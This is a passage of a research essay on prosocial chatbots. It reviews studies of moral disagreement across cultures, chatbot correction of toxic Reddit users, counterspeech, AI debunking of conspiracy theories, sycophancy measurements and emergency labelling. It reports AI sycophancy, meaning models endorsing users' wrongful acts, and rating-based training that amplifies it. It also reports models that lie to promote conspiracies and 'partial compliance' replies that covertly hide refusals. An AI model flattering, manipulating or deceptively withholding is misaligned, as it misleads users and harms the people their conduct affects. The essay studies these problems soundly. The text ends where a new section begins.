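The dog story seems to show a difference in values, because people who agreed that nobody was hurt still disagreed about whether the family did wrong. An older example, from a study that Haidt and colleagues discuss, is harder to classify. People in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar thought it immoral for a widow to eat fish, while Americans saw the rule as an arbitrary custom. But people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans might also object if they believed that. The two groups may have shared the value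 of respecting a spouse and disagreed about the effects of eating fish.

Some factual differences are much more ordinary. Packing an e-cigarette for a holiday is unremarkable in many places, but Parrish and colleagues note that it is illegal to bring one into Singapore. People may also judge the overdose remark differently if some expect an emergency call to bring an ambulance and others expect the police.

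Misunderstood words and references cause a third kind of disagreement. One of Bui and colleagues' memes carried the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the Germans labelled it hate speech. On New Year's Eve in 2015, hundreds of people in Cologne reported sexual offences, which led to a bitter argument about refugees. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell whom the meme attacks. Lee and colleagues found that sarcasm and raters' personal views on divisive topics caused many of the disagreements about their English posts.

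Only Bui and colleagues counted the reasons for disagreement, by asking seven people with ties to both India and the United States why people in the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. Attitudes to minorities and social norms made up 53.6% of the explanations, which suggests that values mattered most. History, politics and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries made up another 31%. Ambiguity accounted for 10.3% and language errors for 5.2%. But native speakers had checked every translation in advance. Misunderstandings are probably more common in real conversations, where nobody checks a half-joking remark that a user types in a second language.

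### Where people mostly agree

People agree most widely about direct injury to an innocent person. Haidt and colleagues used a story in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him because she wants to use it. Across both countries, 89% of adults and 94% of children wanted someone to stop or punish her, as did at least 77% of every group. Few people anywhere will therefore defend a user who boasts of hitting a stranger, although they may still disagree about what the chatbot should say.

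Remarks about social groups are much more divisive. In D3CODE, regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion than about the other comments, including those that earlier raters had found hard to judge. Bui and colleagues found the least agreement between countries on memes about transgender people (61%) and nationality (69%), and more on ethnicity (77%) and religion (78%). The two studies seem to conflict on religion, perhaps because an insulting meme is easier to judge than a comment that merely mentions Christians or Muslims.

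People can disagree just as much about private duties. In another of Haidt and colleagues' stories, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then stops because he is busy. Among lower-class adults in Recife, 87% thought this would be wrong in any country, compared with 20% of the Philadelphia students. Across all the adults, 42% thought it wrong everywhere, but only 20% wanted anyone to stop or punish him. So a chatbot's correct prediction that people will disapprove of what a user did doesn't show that they would want anyone to stop or punish the user.

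## Whether correction changes what people believe or do

A chatbot's objection may change nothing, even when nearly everyone condemns what the user said. Suppose a man complains that immigrants commit most of the crime in his town. If the chatbot objects, he might come to doubt the claim (a change of belief), dislike immigrants less (a change of attitude), or stop insulting his neighbours online (a change of conduct). Each can happen without the others, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest.

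The chatbot can object by correcting a fact, such as giving the user the crime figures, or by invoking a norm, such as telling him it's wrong to insult people for where they come from. The most impressive results so far come from researchers who corrected facts and measured beliefs, but a prosocial chatbot mostly invokes norms, and its developers hope to improve conduct.

### An experiment on Reddit

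Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, came closest to testing that hope. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, including one for pictures of cute animals and two about India. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they messaged 7,393 people whose comments had recently been removed in moderation and were also rated as toxic by an automatic classifier. Of these, 893 agreed to take part without any offer of payment. The researchers randomly assigned 553 to talk to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that didn't.

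In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version had only general instructions to explain kindly why the comment was inappropriate. Another told stories about the dangers of toxic comments. A third version's prompt contained the community's rules (an injunctive norm) and a suggestion to point out that most people never post toxic content (a descriptive norm).

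Many users defended themselves or found the chatbot condescending, and the researchers changed their approach for the second wave. The invitation no longer mentioned the removed comment. The chatbot opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the user had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of. The researchers instructed it to be casual and avoid judging.

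The share of conversations in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One user called the conversation cathartic. Another explained that they were lonely, asked for help online and responded to rejection with pent-up anger.

Yet in the four weeks after the comment's removal, none of the five versions made a significant difference to any measure of toxic behaviour in either wave, compared with the control group. Foote and colleagues measured the average toxicity of people's comments, the proportion that were toxic, whether moderators removed another one and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

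The better conversations are hard to interpret because fewer people accepted the gentler invitation. About 20% of those invited agreed in the first wave and 9% in the second. If each wave had invited 1,000 people and everyone who agreed had gone on to chat, the observed rates imply about 24 reflective conversations and 58 hostile ones in the first wave, and about 31 and 10 in the second. So the second approach led to far fewer hostile conversations but only a few more reflective ones, perhaps because angry people ignored the invitation.

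The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the waves, and they changed the invitation, opening question and instructions at the same time. They also switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 during the study. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better. But Foote and colleagues thought the chatbots were already patient and capable in conversation, so fluency probably wasn't the main problem.

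The experiment could also have missed a small effect. In the first wave, the average toxicity of people who had a chatbot fell by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.15. In the second it rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.22. A rough way to combine the waves is to weight each estimate *d* by its precision, using its standard error *SE*:

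combined effect = (d₁/SE₁² + d₂/SE₂²) / (1/SE₁² + 1/SE₂²).

The estimate is almost exactly zero, give or take 0.14. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation is still possible. Many conversations were also very short, with the median user sending three messages and at least a quarter of users sending one or none.

People who had reflective conversations with the chatbot didn't improve measurably more than those who hadn't. Foote and colleagues suspect that the people who had these conversations had little to improve. Users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to turn hostile with the chatbot, which fits this explanation. A developer who judged the chatbot by how often users expressed remorse would have considered the second wave a success.

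### Public replies on Twitter

Researchers have had slightly more success with counterspeech, which opposes hateful speech without removing it. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues' *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* describes a 2021 trial with 1,350 Twitter users that compared replies that appealed to empathy, used humour or warned of consequences. Only the appeals to empathy worked consistently, increasing deletion of the original tweet by 0.2 standard deviations and reducing xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations.

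The team's own summary, the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, describes the second result as about a third fewer racist or xenophobic posts. That sounds much bigger than a tenth of a standard deviation, but both figures can be right if users differed so much in how often they posted that a fall of a third was small by comparison.

Some of the same researchers ran a larger follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They replied publicly to senders of 2,102 racist or xenophobic tweets in the United States. Some replies asked the sender to imagine being in the minority's position, some relayed a minority member's experience, and some asked the sender to remember being attacked online. Others only expressed disapproval.

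Of the senders who got no reply, 5.1% deleted the tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who got one of the replies about perspective and 6.6% of those who got disapproval. Only the increase from the perspective replies, 0.14 standard deviations, was statistically significant. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of what the no-reply group posted and 0.3% of what each of the other groups posted, but neither difference was significant. The follow-up supports the earlier result on deletion but leaves the effect on later conduct uncertain. It also offers little evidence that empathy works better than plain disapproval, since the two did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

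People can delete a tweet without changing their minds. Among 418 replies from the senders, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobia or attacked the account that had objected. Gennaro and colleagues suggest that senders may partly be responding to the loss of their audience's approval. Tweets that drew replies about perspective averaged 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 in the control group. This mechanism isn't available in a private chat because there is no audience.

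Facts don't always help against hatred. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, describes an experiment by Carthy and Sarma in which correcting false information in hate speech left participants more willing to see violence as legitimate. That willingness fell most when participants argued against terrorist rhetoric themselves. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, replies that simply stated an opinion without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they weren't factual. That study observed discussions rather than assigning replies at random, so calmer discussions may simply have attracted calmer replies.

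### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The results for factual beliefs are much stronger. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory by answering the evidence they had given. The others discussed something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

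The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations did, and 27% of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was still present two months later. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

Costello and colleagues later found that they had applied the study's screening rules inconsistently and published a dataset with faulty rows, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data they released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, rather than 2,190. The average fall in belief is still about 20%.

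Other experiments suggest that chatbots change beliefs mainly through the evidence they present. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. This made no significant difference. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracies despite being seen as AI.

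The latest work examines conspiracy theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers have shown chatbots can reduce belief in such theories before they become entrenched.

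Costello and colleagues' 2024 study asked participants what they intended to do but didn't check whether they did it. Participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intentions to join a protest in support of it were already low and didn't fall significantly.

### From false beliefs to prejudice

Correcting a false belief about a group might also reduce hostility towards it. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Some discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Others discussed working from home. A third group just read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

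The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home, a fall of 16%. Reading the warning lowered it by only about 4 points. Participants' overall opinion of Jews rose by just 0.95 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Many already liked Jews despite believing the theory, so their opinion had less room to improve. Among the 266 who started out unfavourable, opinion improved by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

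Roughly half of both effects remained after about a month, as estimated by a method that traces each person's initial change. A simpler comparison between the groups still showed an effect on belief, but none on attitudes among people who had started out unfavourable. That group was so small that the lasting effect on prejudice is uncertain.

These are the main results in standard deviations. The researchers didn't all calculate them in the same way, so only large gaps mean much.

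| Study | What changed | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory, two experiments | −1.15 and −0.79 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory | −0.64 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Favourable opinion of Jews, all participants | +0.04, not significant |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Xenophobic tweets over four weeks | −0.1 |
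| Gennaro and colleagues | Xenophobic share of tweets over four weeks | −0.08, not significant |
| Foote and colleagues | Toxicity of comments over four weeks, two waves | −0.09 and +0.05, neither significant |

### Why success with facts need not carry over to norms

A chatbot can supply information that someone who believes the moon landing was staged lacks, but someone who insults strangers usually knows already that people disapprove. Many of the Reddit users called their own behaviour toxic. Some didn't care, and others accepted the norm but claimed an exception, like the one who wrote, "I only act toxic to other people acting toxic." Repeating the norm would tell this person nothing new, and the chatbot couldn't easily dispute the exception because it had seen only one side of the quarrel.

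Even a user who sincerely agrees with a correction has to act on it later, perhaps while somebody is insulting them. One participant observed that cursing and calling people out had become "the norm" online. This descriptive norm may have influenced users against the correction, much as the litter in Cialdini's car park influenced drivers. Some users may also have felt reactance, the resistance people feel to advice that seems to limit their freedom.

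The gap could also come from how the studies were run. Costello's participants were paid volunteers who rated their own beliefs minutes after the conversation, while Foote and colleagues tracked unpaid people's behavior for a month. Costello's results might have looked just as modest if the study had tracked what the conspiracy believers posted afterwards. None of these experiments compares facts with norms for the same people and the same outcome. Rabb's warning comes closest because it condemned the belief without giving evidence, but it was only one sentence, so it can't fairly be compared with a whole conversation.

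Stories, as well as facts, can change people. In field experiments that Foote and colleagues describe, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that short, non-judgemental exchanges of stories with canvassers reduced prejudice for months. The canvassers were human and talked to people directly, which may matter more for reducing prejudice than for presenting factual evidence.

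Harmful conduct sometimes rests on a factual mistake. A parent who says "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child" may believe that the medicine is poisonous, and the conspiracy experiments give some reason to hope that patient, specific evidence would help. But if the parent can't afford the medicine, neither that evidence nor a rule about caring for one's children will help much. The chatbot therefore has to find out why the parent is refusing treatment before it corrects anything.

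### Is effective correction manipulation?

Some of the Reddit users thought the chatbot was manipulating them. One described its talk of accountability as gaslighting, and another predicted that it would end up "happily controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech". This objection becomes more serious as correction becomes more effective. A chatbot that can cut confidence in a belief by a fifth in under ten minutes gives its owner a great deal of influence, especially if a billion people use it.

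The usual reply is that giving someone a reason is different from covertly pressuring them. The user can see a reason, check it, argue with it or ignore it, whereas flattery and invented evidence generally stop working once the user recognises them. A reasonable test is whether the chatbot could tell the user exactly what it was trying to do and still persuade them.

The conspiracy dialogues do fairly well on this test. Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, and a professional fact-checker who reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations rated 127 true and one misleading. Boissin's experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on hiding the source. Gennaro and colleagues, by contrast, used fake accounts to reply to xenophobic tweets, so the senders didn't know who was addressing them or why.

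But users may be unable to tell good reasons from bad ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for debunking. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against it.

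This is a serious problem for the reply, because a false reason can look just as open as a true one. Model replies in the 2024 study often ran to hundreds of words, and few people could check that much during a short conversation, so developers have to provide most of the protection. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so. A later correction could also undo the damage. Participants who had heard the debunking wrote much more accurate mock social media posts, while promoting the theory had little effect on what people wrote.

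Telling a chatbot to be accurate helps less with norms than with facts. Evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but it can't show in the same way that a woman should forgive the relatives who threw her out. A statement like "most people never post toxic comments" may be true and still work mainly as social pressure, because it gives no reason to think toxic comments are wrong. To reason openly with the user, the chatbot would have to say whom the comment hurts and how, and let the user disagree.

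## How users respond to agreement, refusal and criticism

Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which makes sense if people prefer the replies that do them good. They often do, since rude or muddled answers are usually unhelpful too. But a man who asks whether he was unfair to his sister has a stake in the answer, and he may give the highest rating to the reply that excuses him.

### How often models take the user's side

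Myra Cheng and her colleagues compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint that the journal *Science* published in expanded form in March 2026. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. From these labels they calculated

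endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies).

| What users wrote | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher |
| 2,000 accounts of quarrels in which a Reddit forum blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements of problematic acts | not measured | 47% |

Overall, models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did according to the preprint, and 49% more according to the journal article. It isn't clear whether these figures are relative increases or differences in percentage points. For example, a rate 48% higher than the human rate of 39% would be about 58%, but the article's chart labels the figure as the difference from the human rate, which would make the models' rate about 87%. The human rate in the second row is 0% because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts whose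 writers the forum had blamed.

The statements in the third row are the most like harmful remarks. In one, a user considers lying about when they sent some documents. The 47% rate is calculated only from replies that took a clear side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the acts.

The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and Cheng and colleagues warn that they probably reflect prevailing American norms. They got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements of the Reddit quarrels instead. But an American columnist might support a man who refuses to take in his widowed mother when hardly anyone in his own town would. Whether a model that backed him seemed balanced or sycophantic would then depend on whose norms were used to judge it.

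### What agreement does to people

The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the journal article added a third, for a total of 2,405. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts whose real writers the forum had blamed, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and half got one with the opposite instructions.

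People who got the affirming replies were more certain they had been right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and by 0.49 in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it for advice.

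A warmer tone didn't significantly change these effects of flattery on participants' judgement. Neither did telling them that a person had written the reply, although they trusted a supposed human more than an AI.

These experiments compare affirmation with disapproval and include no balanced reply, so they can't show how much the flattering chatbot raised people's confidence and how much the disapproving one lowered it. In the real quarrels, the researchers heard only one side and had asked for ambiguous cases, so it is unclear who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them, not the flattering one. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because outsiders had blamed the writer, but participants were judging somebody else's conduct as if it were their own.

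Warning users about flattery may not stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people each talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted it less and thought it less objective, but they were not significantly less sure of being right or more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but a company that relied on such a warning would mostly be protecting itself rather than its users.

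### Newer models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models, collecting the replies from their consumer apps in April and May 2026. They used different measures from Cheng's, so the scores don't show whether models have improved. In the most useful test, they gave each model 1,000 quarrels twice, once as told by each party, and asked whether the writer was at fault. A model that clears both writers seems to favor whoever is writing, although in some quarrels nobody is to blame. Klem and Peters ran this test in the consumer apps and through the direct connections that companies offer to developers.

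| Model | Cleared both writers, app | Cleared both writers, developer connection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |

Three of the four models took both sides about twice as often in the app as through the developer connection. Researchers nearly always test sycophancy through the developer connection, so they may have underestimated how much of it most users experience. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. But the same model did far worse outside its app, so the difference could just as easily come from instructions that the company adds to the app.

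Klem and Peters also had GPT-4o judge the apps' longer replies to people whom Reddit had blamed, and it classified 89 to 96% of the replies as validating the user. This is much weaker evidence, partly because GPT-4o agreed only modestly with human annotators. A more basic problem is that these tests count some tactful replies as flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote Reddit comments to acknowledge the other person's point of view, hedge a little and stress common ground. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict, usually that the poster was wrong, in 97.9% of cases, but they scored much higher for social sycophancy.

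### What users think of refusals

Cheng's participants rated opinions about their own conduct, whereas Zheng and colleagues studied people who wanted a chatbot to do something. Each of their 480 participants read eight requests, imagined an innocent motive for half and a malicious one for the rest, and rated a reply to each. This gave 3,840 ratings of five kinds of reply.

People liked full compliance best, whatever motive they were acting out, and liked a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" least. They liked a refusal somewhat better if it gave reasons or offered something related instead. Partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail, was the most popular alternative to full compliance. It lost less than half as much goodwill as a flat refusal.

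The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the person expected. The kind of reply even influenced what people considered ethically appropriate, after Zheng and colleagues had controlled for the motive. Someone playing a bully who wants offensive jokes is pleased to get them, but that doesn't justify supplying them. Developers can therefore use ratings to choose how a chatbot refuses, but not to decide when it should refuse.

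The result is an imperfect guide even to wording, because partial compliance can mislead users. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no acknowledgement that anything is being withheld. They call the effect an illusion of compliance. A user who asks how to get into a locked phone and receives general remarks about phone security may conclude that the chatbot knows no more, or may act on an answer that is missing an important step. Anthropic's constitution rules out deliberate vagueness of this kind.

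A chatbot can also give part of an answer and admit that it has left something out. The closest reply in the experiment was redirection, which openly declined to give specifics and offered related information. People liked it less than the vague reply. The two replies also differed in content, so this doesn't prove that users dislike candour. But it suggests that a developer who picked the most popular refusal could end up with a chatbot that hides its refusals. Safe completions, which also leave out dangerous detail, avoid this problem only if the model tells users what it has omitted.

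All the participants lived in the United States, were role-playing and saw a single reply to each request. Most importantly, they had asked for something, whereas a user who confesses to ignoring an overdose hasn't asked for anything the chatbot could partly supply. The ranking of refusals may therefore not apply to him.

### What users think of criticism

People may accept criticism more readily when it comes as a suggestion. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people in the United States to imagine they were about to break a sensible resolution. Each person considered one situation that mainly affected themselves, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and one that affected society, such as flying to see a relative or not voting. A chatbot then tried to dissuade them in one of three styles.

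The direct chatbot said things like "You should not use a hosepipe. You should use a watering can". The polite one asked whether the person had considered an alternative. The third seemed to reveal its disapproval by accident and then correct itself, as in "perhaps not the most health-conscious choice. Maybe consider a colorful salad". Cox and colleagues call this verbal leakage.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
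|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The direct style produced the most obvious reactance. One participant said it "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", but admitted the chatbot was right. The polite style did best on nearly everything a prosocial chatbot needs, but many participants found it bland, and one said they would probably just forget about it. The slips struck people as funnier and more human, although some found them snide, and one participant felt so ashamed that they said they probably wouldn't eat.

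Cox and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping people engaged. The evidence on reactance is stronger, because the evidence on engagement consists of surprise ratings and participants' comments. The three styles made people stop and think to about the same degree, and the boring style persuaded them most. A developer who wants people to come back might still choose the slips, but these are staged, and they appeal to people partly because they look accidental.

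The comparison also put the direct chatbot at a disadvantage, because it gave orders, often without reasons, while some of the polite messages explained the benefit of the alternative. A direct reply that said what was wrong and why might have done better. The result still raises doubts about having a chatbot repeat rules of thumb, since many of them begin "You should" and sound much like the least successful style.

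The participants in this experiment hadn't hurt anyone, and they were all supposed to have accepted the goal already. The study by Isley and colleagues is closer to the case of harmful remarks because it used replies that told people they had behaved badly. Its 200 participants compared original replies to Reddit posts with more receptive versions that kept the same verdict. On a seven-point scale, they rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals, but those of models' replies only 0.13 points higher, perhaps because models already write that way. They also thought the person being addressed would be more likely to listen to the receptive version. Even participants who agreed that this person was in the wrong preferred the receptive version.

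So people don't always prefer the answer that excuses someone, at least when they are judging a stranger. People may respond less favorably to criticism of themselves, but nobody in this experiment was being criticized.

### From ratings to behaviour

A slight preference for flattery among raters can turn into a strong habit in a model. Suppose raters choose between an affirming reply and a critical one, and the affirming reply wins with probability *p*. Developers commonly train a reward model to give each reply a score *r* that predicts such choices:

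p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ is the score of the affirming reply and r₂ that of the critical one. They then adjust the chatbot so that it earns high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. If β measures how strongly the training pulls it back towards that behaviour, the ideal result is

new odds of affirming = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the affirming reply, the original chatbot gives the two replies equally often, and β is 0.1, a typical value. Training then raises the odds of the affirming reply from 1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the chatbot affirms the user 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who preferred criticism have almost no influence on what it does. Real training stops short of this theoretical result and includes other goals, but it pushes the chatbot in the same direction.

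Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably already made models more sycophantic, though they didn't measure it. The best-known case supports their argument, with OpenAI withdrawing an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

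However, the scores used to train chatbots don't always match users' preferences. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues examined often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Developers can therefore train chatbots to respond in ways users like less, and some have committed to doing so through their rules against flattery and moralising.

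Choosing what to use in place of the user's approval is harder. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) proposes one answer. A model lists the people whom the user's conduct affects and chooses the three most relevant. It then drafts ten replies and predicts whether the user and each of the three would find each reply unacceptable. The researchers train the model to prefer replies that it predicts none of the four would reject. For example, if a researcher asks whether to let an AI write his peer reviews, the model predicts whether the people whose papers he is reviewing would find "Sounds like you need to prioritize self-care" an unacceptable reply.

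This training cut the endorsement rate for statements of intended harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. When Reddit had blamed the user for a quarrel, the share of replies that took the user's side fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. One model took a clear stance on only 16% of the harmful statements before the training but 86% afterwards, so its main change was to object much more often. It also blamed more people whom Reddit had cleared.

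This gives the absent wife or sister some influence over how a chatbot learns to reply, which users' ratings don't. But the model has to guess what she is like, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be a stereotype. A model that wrongly assumed every grandmother wanted a reconciliation would train itself to give the bad advice in the abortion dialogue.

### What approval can tell the four views

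Cheng's experiments give some support to guiding users by social rules, because people who read criticism were more willing to apologise than people who read praise, which is the sort of change Kim and colleagues hope for. But this result concerns what people said they would do straight after reading, and the Reddit experiment found no change in how people behaved over the following weeks. Users' lower ratings are a weak objection to guiding users this way. We should expect some disappointment from users who were wrong, and the studies of wording suggest that developers can avoid much of the irritation without changing the verdict.

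The results for neutral replies are worse. Kim and colleagues had no direct evidence that users take neutral replies for approval, but Cheng and colleagues report that participants often did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to prefer neutral replies. When a user told it that he didn't love his girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend, it answered that his feelings were valid and that the cheating "doesn't define your worth as a person". The model had learned to avoid judging the act, and comforted the user instead. An open refusal at least avoids this, and its unpopularity doesn't make it wrong, but a user who gets only a refusal may take his question to a more agreeable chatbot.

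People who want a chatbot to engage on the user's own terms can't treat high ratings as proof that it is listening well, since flattery earns them too. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. This suggests that checking whether the other person ever comes up is a better test of a sympathetic chatbot than the user's satisfaction. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that mainly asked questions and withheld its verdict, so the kind of reply this view recommends remains largely untried.

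Isley and colleagues also found that instructions to be more receptive can make models defer to the user. The models stayed independent when the researchers first anchored them to their own judgement of the case and then asked for tact. A developer could order instructions the same way for a chatbot that corrects people and for one that mostly listens.

Cheng, Zheng and Cox all recruited people in the United States, which is the main difficulty for those who want norms to vary by culture. A hedged suggestion that seems considerate in Ohio might sound evasive in Amsterdam, and people in Seoul might expect a different kind of tact. Local ratings would be a sensible way to find out, as long as developers use them only for wording. If people rated the verdict itself, the gay man's neighbours could outvote him.

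## When a remark signals danger

Talk of suicide, an attack or a medical emergency raises the question of whether to bring in another person, and whom, because a chatbot can't examine a patient or sit with anyone overnight. After a clumsy reply to an insult or a confession, the conversation usually continues and the chatbot can do better, but someone who writes that they have just taken an overdose may not be able to keep talking. A wrong decision about involving others can also do more damage than a badly worded reply, since a user can't ignore police sent to their home as they could a reproach.

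### One vote in three

ProsocialDialog labels these remarks "needs intervention". Following an online legal encyclopedia, Kim and colleagues define this as a situation that requires "immediate action to remedy harm or avert danger to life, health or property". The examples they gave annotators are broader than this definition. They include suicide and threats of murder, but also "illegal activities" and "medical or health issues" in general, so an annotator who followed the list could call for intervention over shoplifting or a sore back.

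The annotators' instructions also said that a chatbot's replies can't resolve such a situation, but in the dialogues the chatbot carries on as if they could. In one, a man says he will knee in the face anyone he sees kneeling for the anthem. All three of his lines carry the label. The worker playing the chatbot tells him that he needs help and that other people have a right to free speech, but never tries to involve anyone else. A model trained on this dialogue learns to recognise a threat and then argue with the person making it.

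One vote out of three is enough for this label, because Kim and colleagues thought that emergencies "cannot be missed". Suppose, with invented figures, that each annotator wrongly sees an emergency in 5% of harmless remarks, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the three raises a false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%.

Suppose also that each annotator misses 20% of real emergencies.

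| Votes required | False alarms | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% |

In 1,000 remarks that include 20 real emergencies, requiring one vote instead of two would catch about two more emergencies and raise about 130 more false alarms. That is a good policy if an alarm only makes the chatbot mention a helpline, but a terrible one if each alarm sends police to someone's home. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm, so it can't be chosen from the labels alone.

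In practice, the annotators' errors are unlikely to be independent, since all three read the same ambiguous line and the same broad list of examples. If they always made the same mistakes, every voting rule would produce 5% false alarms and 20% missed emergencies.

### Finding rare emergencies among millions of users

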